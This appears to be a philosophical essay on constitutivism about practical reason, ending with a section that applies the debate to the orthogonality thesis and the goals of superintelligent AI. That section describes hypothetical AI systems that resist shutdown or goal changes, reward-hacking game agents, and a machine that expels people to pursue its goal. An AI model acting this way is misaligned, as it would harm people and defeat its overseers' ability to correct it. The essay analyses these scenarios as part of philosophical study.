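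Kieran Setiya's work suggests that agency requires much less. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), he argues that people can act for reasons without seeing anything good in what they do, and that the nature of action is too thin to yield substantive standards of practical reason. For example, a man may slam a door so that his family will hear it, yet see nothing good in slamming it or in their hearing it. He still knows what he is doing and why. If action requires no more than this, standards for action as such won't require him to close the door quietly. Setiya bases the standards of practical reason on ethical virtue instead, and holds that reasoning well about what to do means reasoning as someone of good character would. Ferrero admits that he has no ready answer to this doubt about content, so even if he is right that nobody can stand outside agency, agency may yield very few norms.

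### Martians and Saturnians

Leffler thinks that even if constitutivists are right about what agency is, they have a problem with beings like the merchant, whom he calls sophisticated shmagents. These beings are intelligent and knowledgeable, and they appear to deliberate and act for reasons, but they lack whatever feature a particular constitutivist uses to explain reasons. His Martians have the psychology that Humeans attribute to people, in which beliefs and desires combine to produce behaviour. Nothing in their minds corresponds to a maxim or a law they could will for everyone. His Saturnians have "besires", single states that both represent the world and move them to act. On Korsgaard's theory, neither Martians nor Saturnians are agents.

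Yet a Martian does what people do with reasons. It notices that something will hurt, takes this to count against doing it, gives this fact more weight than some others, and reaches a conclusion about what to do. Leffler infers that Martians have reasons, or at least "shmeasons" that play exactly the same role. A good theory should explain these in the same way as human reasons, but constitutivists can explain only the reasons of agents. He concludes that their theory is probably false even of humans. Replying that humans may be unable to become Martians doesn't answer him, because his objection concerns how much the theory explains, not whether anyone can escape agency.

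This argument assumes that things with the same role should have the same explanation, which isn't always so. Birds and balloons both stay in the air, but a theory of wings can be right without covering balloons. Constitutivists could similarly say that Martians have reasons that come from a different kind of agency. Leffler mentions two philosophers who might be sympathetic. Douglas Lavin thinks that different kinds of agents may have different norms, and Korsgaard thinks that instincts serve animals as principles. Leffler finds this reply disingenuous when applied to the Martians, because he can stipulate that they are enough like us to have reasons in the ordinary sense.

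But the more he stipulates, the less clear it is that the Martians lack the constitutive features. A Martian that can step back from its desires and decide which to act on seems to need some way of deciding, and Korsgaard will say that this is a principle and that only the categorical imperative can fill that role. Leffler answers in a note that it would take a lot of argument to show that having beliefs and desires requires anything of the sort. That seems right, and Korsgaard needs the same argument to rule out the merchant. If she gives up that argument and accepts several kinds of agency, the norms she derives for humans won't extend to every being that deliberates. A Martian that tortured a human might then violate no standard of its own agency.

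### Freedom as the aim of action

Constitutivists need an aim that is present in every action and specific enough to generate norms. According to *Agency as Normative Kind*, they broadly agree that there is one, although making porridge and going for a walk don't obviously share a motive. Critics suspect that any aim specific enough to generate norms will be one that some agents lack. The opposite suspicion, sometimes called the vagueness challenge, is that an aim general enough to be present in every action won't generate definite norms.

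Freedom is one candidate for such an aim. Sharkey (2016), in *Grounding and Generating the Ethical*, finds in Hegel the idea that each action expresses both the agent's essence as a free being and her understanding of that essence. An action succeeds to the degree that her self-understanding coincides with her freedom. Sharkey draws norms from this idea for both individuals and the state, and his discussion of what it commits people to includes private property and citizenship.

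He also sets out a rival account based on Nietzsche, in which every act of willing aims to overcome resistance and succeeds to the degree that it overcomes the resistance available. The two accounts have the same structure but, as Sharkey acknowledges, entirely different norms follow from them. A woman deciding between a quiet job in local government and a dangerous expedition might get opposite advice. Sharkey prefers the Hegelian account partly because more norms follow from it. That would be a reason to hope the account is true, but it isn't evidence that action has this aim. He also argues that it avoids Nietzsche's criticisms of traditional ethics. That would remove an objection, but it wouldn't show that every action aims at freedom.

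A Hegelian can make the aim harder to lack by restricting the theory to beings with a will, meaning those who can step back from their desires and choose which to satisfy. The theory would then bind human adults, and any Martians who could choose among their desires, but not cats or newborn babies. This restriction is reasonable, since we don't expect cats to keep promises. It also deals with Leffler's complaint that constitutivists can't explain the reasons of beings who deliberate as people do.

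The restriction doesn't make the norms more definite, though. A man who spends a year planning a bank robbery chooses more deliberately than one who grabs some cash on impulse, but his robbery is no better. The Hegelian will say that the patient robber misunderstands his own freedom because he doesn't see how it depends on the freedom of others. The Hegelian may be right, but freedom in this sense involves much more than choosing among desires, and the merchant, who can choose among hers, may not aim at it. The argument for authority relied on a thin notion of freedom, so a Hegelian has to show that this leads to the thick notion used in the argument for content.

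### Agency as something people argue about

Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, partly concedes the charge of equivocation. But he observes that critics can make the charge against only one argument at a time, so someone may still find a better argument. Elijah Millgram has tried to say something more general, suggesting that "action", like "game" in Wittgenstein's discussion, covers many things with no single feature in common. His main evidence is that interesting claims about what distinguishes agency turn out to have exceptions. Walden doesn't think these failures justify pessimism. If agents are as varied as Millgram believes, what philosophers have found out about some of them is a poor guide to the rest.

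Millgram's other argument is an analogy with computer programming. Structured programming was an invention, and it would be odd for computer scientists to argue that programs must by nature be written that way. Millgram thinks the structure of action is likewise a design problem for people to solve, and that philosophers are wrong to look for its fixed essence. He contrasts human beings with an imaginary creature, Piltdown Man, who identifies his surroundings at birth, loads a suitable program, such as fishing by the sea or herding yaks in the mountains, and runs it until he dies. Human beings can change programs and invent new ones, such as inking comics or teaching eighteenth-century French poetry.

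Walden replies that human agency would still have a constitutive nature, because the ability to reprogram oneself would itself be a constitutive feature. He says much the same of Kant's view that reason frees people from instinct and of Sartre's view that no facts about a person determine how she is to live. Kant and Sartre each deny that agency has the sort of nature that a knife or a squirrel has, but their denials are themselves substantive claims about what agency is.

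Walden concludes that agency resembles art. What counts as art is never settled, because artists keep producing new things and audiences keep arguing about whether to accept them. Similarly, people contest what agency is by trying out new ways of living, which others recognise or resist. Constitutivists therefore can't establish a particular principle by declaring it part of what agency is, since someone can always contest it. But Walden suspects that agents can't opt out of the contest. A comics inker needs someone to write the stories and people who recognise her as an inker. Even a religious hermit has to live in a way that a spectator could in principle identify as a hermit's. Walden hopes that recognising others in this way might commit people to something like contractualism, on which moral requirements depend on the standing that people have to make demands on one another. He describes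 this as only a sketch.

Walden's proposal is an ingenious way out of the dilemma, since it replaces a list of principles with an activity. But depending on other people's recognition is different from respecting them. A man who poses as a doctor needs his patients to recognise him as one, and pays close attention to what they will accept, because he wants their money. Walden would have to show that the impostor fails at something agency requires. Piltdown Man is also a difficulty, because he can plan a fishing trip and mend his nets without ever wondering whether to live some other way, and so has much of what the merchant has. If he is an agent, taking part in the contest isn't constitutive of agency as such. If Walden is interested only in human agency, his conclusion applies only to human beings, and a Piltdown Man who learned about it could ask what it has to do with him.

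### Good enough advisers

Smith's constitutivism avoids the problem of the Martians because it explains a person's reasons by the desires of her ideal counterpart, whether or not she has the relevant features herself. Leffler classifies this as partial constitutivism, by which he means any theory that explains reasons by a kind of agency that it would be good or justified to have, rather than one that nobody can lack. He grants that such a theory could explain even Martians' reasons. But he objects that it leaves those reasons underdetermined, because it doesn't explain how to get from the goodness of a certain kind of agency to the reasons people have.

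He asks why anyone should listen to an ideal adviser rather than a "shmideal" one, who is slightly less perfect. Someone cutting bread needs only a knife that is sharp enough, not a perfectly sharp one. Perhaps an adviser who functions well enough as an agent can also be the source of a person's reasons. Leffler adds an example in which the adviser's imperfection seems harmless. This adviser incoherently prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to spaghetti carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. But it prefers spaghetti bolognese to all three, so it always recommends bolognese.

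Smith replies to the pasta example that if the shop has run out of mince, the incoherent adviser can't say which of the other three dishes to make, but a coherent one can. People also need reasons in circumstances they didn't expect, which favours the ideal adviser.

The sharp-enough knife is more of a problem, particularly for moral content. Suppose an ideal agent would want everyone to have the capacities of agency, and a slightly less perfect one would want this only for her compatriots. They will disagree about whether a rich man has a reason to pay for a school abroad. Smith can say that the second agent is worse as an agent, but it doesn't follow that her desires can't determine the rich man's reasons. He could add that any standard short of perfection would be arbitrary, but this assumes that a perfect agent's desires determine our reasons. One could also settle how to treat the value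 of agency before deriving anything else, but Leffler thinks that this concedes the problem. He leaves open that some version of constitutivism could avoid both of his objections.

Smith also has to describe the ideal correctly. Paakkunainen, in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that common negative assumptions about disability distort people's views of human agency and its excellences, making it hard to notice that some disabled forms of agency may be compatible with excellence. A philosopher might assume, for instance, that good agents manage their affairs alone, and so count a man as defective because he plans his week with a support worker. The argument casts doubt on constitutivists' ability to know agency's standards of excellence, but doesn't show that there are none. The problem is more serious for thick conceptions, which make more claims that prejudice could distort.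 In 2018 Paakkunainen proposed testing accounts of agency against widely shared judgements about reasons, but this test might not expose the mistake, because the same assumptions could have influenced those judgements.

### Norms that stand apart from an agent's ends

In 2019 Sergio Tenenbaum argued that even if constitutivists found an inescapable norm that requires a good deal, people could still be alienated from it. He accepts that appeals to the inescapability of agency answer some versions of Enoch's objection, but he worries that constitutivists don't adequately explain how the norms of agency relate to the particular ends an agent pursues.

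A woman nursing her father, for example, wants him to be comfortable. If agency also requires her to constitute herself as a unified person, this looks like a second concern, about herself. Even if she cannot give it up and it never conflicts with looking after him, it is unclear why she should take it into account when deciding how to care for him.

Tenenbaum finds a solution in Kant's formalism, which treats a constitutive norm as the form that the pursuit of any end takes, not as a further end. The instrumental principle is the easiest case. When the merchant hires a crew because she intends to sail, doing so is part of being serious about the voyage and doesn't serve a separate aim of being efficient. It is much harder to see why paying the crew fairly should belong to the form of her voyage in the same way. A Kantian has to show that it does. Otherwise, the norms that fit most naturally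 with people's particular ends will be those that give the least guidance about which ends to have.

### Authority without content

A constitutivist who won the argument about authority but lost the one about content could still defend a few norms. People would have to keep their plans consistent, and either take the necessary means to their ends or give up those ends. They might also have to attend to evidence about whether their means will work. These norms would apply to the merchant whatever she wanted and however little she cared about them.

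This result would show that error theory is false, and so is Enoch's premise that constitutive standards need a prior reason behind them. Robust realists would no longer need irreducibly normative truths to explain why an inconsistent plan is a mistake.

But norms of this kind govern only how an agent's ends, plans and beliefs fit together. Allen, who has every motive to murder his uncle, could comply with them equally well by choosing a poison that works or by giving up the idea of murder. If he has a reason to spare his uncle, it has to come from somewhere else, perhaps an irreducibly normative truth or a richer form of agency that he has reason to value. A constitutivist could accept either explanation, but she would no longer be deriving the wrongness of murder from the bare fact that Allen is an agent.

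## What follows for the final goals of artificial agents

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes an artificial agent similar to the merchant who plans well but aims at neither self-constitution nor self-understanding. He argues that a machine could be far better than people at working out how to achieve goals and still have only a pointless final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Constitutivists seem to have a reply, because a highly intelligent machine is presumably an agent and so subject to whatever agency requires.

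### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom claims that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph whose points represent possible agents. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

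Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He sets aside richer notions of rationality. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit is right, because the man could still be extremely good at getting what he prefers.

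Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts that nobody can fully understand without being moved to act on them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to fully understand them and still be superb at achieving its goals. Bostrom finds support in Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without a desire, but he doesn't rely on it. If some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might still have a desire strong enough to override them, or become highly intelligent without ever forming them.

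The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom says in a note that it doesn't imply that designers could easily give a machine any goal they liked. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people infer stronger claims from this theoretical possibility, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Constitutivists could therefore either refute the thesis, by showing that many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or leave it unchallenged and argue that the dangerous combinations are unlikely.

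### A constitutivist argument against it

To refute the thesis, a constitutivist would need an argument like this:

1. Any highly capable system is an agent in the sense that constitutivists have in mind.
2. Agency requires agents to have certain final goals, or not to have certain others.
3. Agents pursue the final goals that agency requires of them.
4. So a highly capable system can't have just any final goal.

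Petersen (2016) comes close to stating this argument in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He mentions the tradition of Kant and Korsgaard, on which an agent who seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby ethical. If that is right, and only coherent agents can be intelligent, he says, then superintelligent machines must be ethical. He considers the view too controversial to build on, and cites Allan Gibbard's reply to Korsgaard that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. But even if Korsgaard could answer Gibbard, the argument would have trouble because each of its premises is doubtful.

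### Whether a capable system must be an agent

Suppose engineers build a machine that predicts and plans better than any human being and whose only final goal is to count the sand on Boracay. A follower of Korsgaard inspects it and concludes that it isn't an agent, because he finds nothing in it that corresponds to a law it could will for everyone. The machine is a shmagent, and it can keep counting without having to argue, as Enoch's shmagent does, that it has no reason to care whether it is an agent.

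The best replies to Enoch's shmagent don't help here. Even if Silverstein and Ferrero are right that a shmagent can't have reasons or seriously ask for them, a machine can dig up a beach without having reasons or asking for them. Whether shmagents are possible matters little to Enoch's objection but a great deal to the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is true if a highly capable shmagent could have any goal, even if agents could not.

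Constitutivists therefore have to argue that nothing could be highly capable without being an agent in their sense. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, don't discuss constitutivism, but they make the sort of argument constitutivists need. They claim that the usual case for thinking AI might destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who expect superintelligent machines to escape human control are thinking of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on it. Their objection is much like Tiffany's complaint about thin and thick agency.

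Müller and Cannon reject the reply that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. A program with superhuman skill at chess threatens nobody, they argue, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to recognise facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. They think a system able to do this should also be able to ask whether winning is worthwhile. Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. On the usual view, it could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but it could never conclude that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary.

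The line isn't as arbitrary as they suggest. The program's chance of winning depends on whether someone is about to cut the power, but not on whether other things are more important than winning. However wide its search for better ways to win, it would find the first fact but not the second. The program might still entertain the thought that other things are more important, perhaps to predict what people will do. Dung accepts this in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, and thinks a superintelligence might even be the best at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers. But if all it wants is paperclips, it has no motive to exchange that goal for a better one, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

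Müller and Cannon consider this possibility and ask whether there can be moral insight without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligent AI without motivation is possible or would be dangerous. Only the first question is a difficulty for Dung, since the sand-counting machine is motivated, but not morally. Their stronger point is that human beings reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either. That is hard to believe, since it implies that parents care about their children only as a means to something else. He also suggests that the processes that determine an AI system's final goals may be independent of its reasoning in a way that human goals aren't. This is a better answer, though it depends on how engineers build such systems.

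Even if general intelligence lets a machine revise its goals, the machine may not revise them as constitutivists hope. In the podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, Blackman describes the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, who appear on the episode, as arguing that nobody can align the values of an artificial general intelligence with human values. They say the intellectual capacities that make it generally intelligent would also give it the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* similarly suggests that a system's ability to explore and develop its own goals may lead it away from human norms. If these arguments succeed, agency in a rich sense makes a machine's goals harder to predict, and premise 1 doesn't help someone who wants to limit those goals.

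A machine's agency might matter for other reasons. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) observe that people increasingly discuss artificial general intelligence as a potential subject with moral status. But something can have moral status and still have terrible goals, as some humans do.

### Whether agency requires any particular goal

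Constitutivists can defend premise 1 by adopting a thin conception of agency that covers anything able to plan. But then they must give up premise 2, because the sand counter meets the standards of thin agency better than anyone, by keeping its plans consistent and taking the means to its ends.

Bostrom argues that almost any intelligent agent would have instrumental reasons to keep itself in existence and to prevent changes to its final goals, because it would achieve less of its current goals if it stopped existing or its goals changed. These aims are nearly as widespread as a constitutive aim would have to be, but the sand counter would protect itself only to go on counting. Someone who discovered an aim in every capable system would still have to show that the systems pursued it for its own sake, and even then the aim might make them more dangerous.

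Petersen tries to derive ethics from coherence without assuming that Korsgaard is right. He observes that most goals are too complicated to program in advance. "Maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether it must be able to hold paper that someone might use. So the machine will have to learn what its final goal is. But learning seems to require a standard of correctness, and if some further goal provides that standard, then that goal is the final one. Petersen therefore proposes coherence as the standard. The machine looks for the specification of its goal that fits best with its beliefs and its other aims, just as people do when they work out what they really want.

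Petersen next argues that a coherent agent treats its future selves as partners in a shared plan. The example is Hortense, a character borrowed from Sharon Street, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to think about hiring thugs to drag her there. A program that can copy itself will find no sharp line between a future self and a distinct successor that carries on the same project. It will also see that it stands to its human designers as its successors stand to it, and that the designers' goals are connected with other people's. So a machine that reasons coherently about its goal will end up taking everyone's goals into account, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

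The weak point in Petersen's argument is the step from successors back to designers. A machine wants its successors to share its goal because otherwise they won't achieve it, but this gives it no reason to share its designers' goals. A woman may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and accept this as the reason she exists without making it her own goal. Petersen could reply that she already has goals of her own, whereas a machine that is still working out its goal has nothing better to go on than what its designers intended. That is reasonable if the machine is trying to find out what they intended. But then its designers have given it an aim beyond coherence, and whether it becomes ethical depends on their having done so.

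Petersen offers his argument as a devil's advocate and puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also admits an exception. If engineers could describe a prototype paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and range of sizes, a machine might become superintelligent while pursuing that simple goal, without having to learn anything about what the goal was. He says people would then be "in serious trouble". Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible, so a single one would vindicate him.

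### Motives and standards

A requirement can have authority over someone who violates it. If Allen has a decisive reason not to murder his uncle, he still has it as he pours the poison, and nobody could have inferred from the reason alone that he would refrain. So whether Premise 3 is true depends on what kind of thing a constitutive aim is, not just on whether agency's requirements have authority.

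On some theories the aim is a motive that every agent actually has. Singh points out in *What's in an Aim?* that Velleman and Katsafanas both hold this view. For them, behaviour counts as action only if the agent's pursuit of a particular goal regulates it, and the goal is a state of the agent's psychology. On other theories the aim, or the principle that takes its place, is a standard that agents can fail to meet. Smith's ideal agent is one such standard, and real agents fall well short of it.

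If every agent has a certain motive, then no agent can have sand-counting as its only final goal, so such a theory would limit the goals that agents can have, though the limit might be slight. If Velleman is right, the sand counter also wants to understand what it is doing, and counting sand will make perfect sense to a machine that thinks of itself as a sand counter. If Katsafanas is right, it also wants to meet and overcome resistance, which it could do by overcoming people who try to defend their beach. In either case, the machine could give sand far more weight than anything else. Bostrom could treat the extra motive as another exception allowed by his "more or less".

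Such a theory is also hard to use for predicting what a machine will do. For Velleman, wanting to understand itself is part of what makes something an agent, so we can't know that a machine is an agent until we know that it has this motive. We can't infer the motive from the machine's intelligence unless intelligence requires it. Velleman's evidence for the motive comes from how people know what they are doing without observing themselves. But a computer program might know what it was doing by consulting a stored copy of its plan, and the plan could guide its behaviour whether or not the program wanted to understand itself.

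Dung says that a successful argument would have to show that a system must have certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks the present state of AI research gives some reason to doubt this. Developers train most advanced systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in ways that earn more of a reward the developers have defined. They can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, as long as it doesn't come too rarely. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points without playing the game as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely, so they are very skilled at pursuing a goal that nobody would want them to have.

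Dung acknowledges limits to this evidence. It assumes that the reward determines the system's final goal, which is easier to accept on his view that attributing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in its behaviour. It may not apply to systems that developers train in other ways. It is also an open question whether training on just any reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. This last point gives constitutivists their best opening. Perhaps nothing could learn to cope with the world in general unless it came to value understanding for its own sake. That would be an important discovery about learning, but researchers would have to make it by studying learning systems, and it would not show whether those systems cared about people.

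Peter Railton's work suggests one way an intelligent system might come to care about people. According to Dung, Railton thinks that the capacities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other as they develop, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung answers that this concerns a system's abilities, not its goals. That is a good answer if responding to someone's pain only means noticing it and reasoning correctly about it, but if it also means being moved by the pain, Railton's hypothesis is about goals too. Even then, the hypothesis concerns how intelligent systems are likely to develop, and Railton doesn't claim that every possible one would develop this way.

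If agency's requirements are standards, premise 3 fails for a simpler reason, because an agent can fall short of them and still be an agent, just as a bad toaster is still a toaster. By Smith's standards the sand counter is a defective agent, because it lacks the desire not to interfere with other agents, but this defect doesn't make it any less effective at pursuing its goal. Korsgaard is an intermediate case, but she too leaves room for bad actions. Even if she is right about agency, then, Petersen is too quick to infer that an intelligent and coherent machine would be ethical.

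Constitutivists could try to rescue premise 3 by insisting that constitutive aims are motives, but Singh argues, much as Enoch does with his example of counting floor tiles, that a motive doesn't gain authority from being universal. Singh proposes that constitutive aims are commitments instead. On this view, someone who believes that it is raining commits herself to its being true, and this act of will makes evidence about the weather a reason for or against believing it. Singh adapts the idea from Ruth Chang, who thinks that committing yourself to someone makes that person's interests reasons for you. People can still fail to live up to the commitment involved in belief, since wishful thinking can influence what they believe.

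Constitutivists thus face a trade-off when they turn to artificial agents. An aim that is a motive helps predict what agents will do, but its authority is doubtful. A standard may have authority, but agents subject to it may do anything. One theory could include both, but its defenders would have to argue separately for the motive and for the standard's authority, and the motive would have to be to meet the standard.

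### One machine and three outcomes

Suppose an artificial agent whose final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay works out that it could count faster if nobody lived there. It is able to drive the islanders out, and it fully understands their objections. What the agent has reason to do depends on how the dispute between constitutivists and robust realists is resolved, but predictions about what it will do depend much less on the outcome.

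**If constitutivism is right** in its most ambitious form, the standards of agency have authority, and constitutivists can show any agent that it is committed to them. The counter may not be an agent by those standards. In that case, if Silverstein is right about shmagents, it has no reason to do anything, although people have excellent reasons to stop it. If the counter is an agent and Smith has described agency correctly, it has a reason to leave the islanders alone, because it would want to if it functioned optimally. If only a thin theory of agency is true, the counter has no reason to spare the islanders, but if it is going to drive them out, it has a reason to choose an efficient way of doing so.

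Knowing that constitutivism was right would let us predict a further motive in the counter only if the constitutive aim were a motive and the counter were an agent. Otherwise we would expect it to drive the islanders out. Proving to the counter that it was committed to respecting them might help, but only if it was disposed to bring its goals into line with what it could prove about its commitments. Skill at finding means to ends doesn't include that disposition, and without it the counter could follow the proof, agree that it was valid and go on as before.

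**If robust realism is right**, the harm to the islanders counts against driving them out, whatever the counter wants and whatever agency turns out to be. A realist may add that reasons apply only to beings able to respond to them, in which case it is unclear whether the counter has any. Either way, the fact that the harm counts against driving them out won't stop the counter unless it recognises that fact and is moved by it.

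Olle Häggström has set out an argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. As Dung presents it, the argument combines moral realism, the claim that people can know moral truths, and moral internalism. The strong version of moral internalism that Dung considers is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they morally ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Unlike internalism about reasons, this is a view about moral judgements. A superintelligence would know the moral truths, so it would judge that it ought to act on them, and so it would be motivated to. Both moral realism and moral internalism have considerable support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

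Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can defeat the moral one. A machine might be an exception in either case. But Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism, without these exceptions, doesn't help. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics might say all the right things and feel no inclination to act on them, but they conclude that he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he doesn't mean what he says or lacks the relevant concepts. They would have to conclude the same about a machine that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

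The argument fails in the same way as the constitutivist one. Internalists can refuse to call the machine's conclusions moral judgements, just as Korsgaard can refuse to call its movements actions, but this changes only the label. If Häggström insisted that a real superintelligence would make genuine moral judgements, since it would know every knowable moral truth, we couldn't infer from a machine's extraordinary abilities that it was a superintelligence in his sense. Robust realism would constrain the counter's goals only if anything as capable as the counter had to recognise reasons and be moved by them, and realists have no more evidence for this than constitutivists do.

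**If only explanatory constitutivism survives**, the nature of agency makes certain considerations reasons, but constitutivists have no argument that a doubter must accept. The counter has the same reasons it would have had under the more ambitious theory. If Smith's explanation is correct and the counter is an agent, it has a reason to leave the islanders alone, even if it has never heard a good argument for doing so. The islanders could truthfully tell the counter that it was acting against its reasons, but they could not expect to show it that its own agency committed it to agreeing. This would matter only if the counter changed its goals when it lost an argument.

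In all three cases, people would do better to predict the counter's behaviour from facts about how it works. Bostrom describes three ways to do this. If the designers were competent enough to build what they intended, people can rely on those intentions. If the machine was copied from a human brain, they can rely on what it inherited from that person. They can also ask what would be useful for almost any goal. This third method suggests that the counter will resist anyone who tries to change its goal, which the islanders could not learn from constitutivism or realism.

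Designers might try to build a machine that was always motivated by the reasons it recognised, so that it did whatever it concluded it had most reason to do. The dispute about reasons would then have practical consequences. If robust realism were true and the machine could find out what reasons there are, it would spare the islanders. If the only reasons were those that thin agency provides, it would find nothing wrong with driving them out, and its designers would have no grounds for saying it was mistaken about its reasons.
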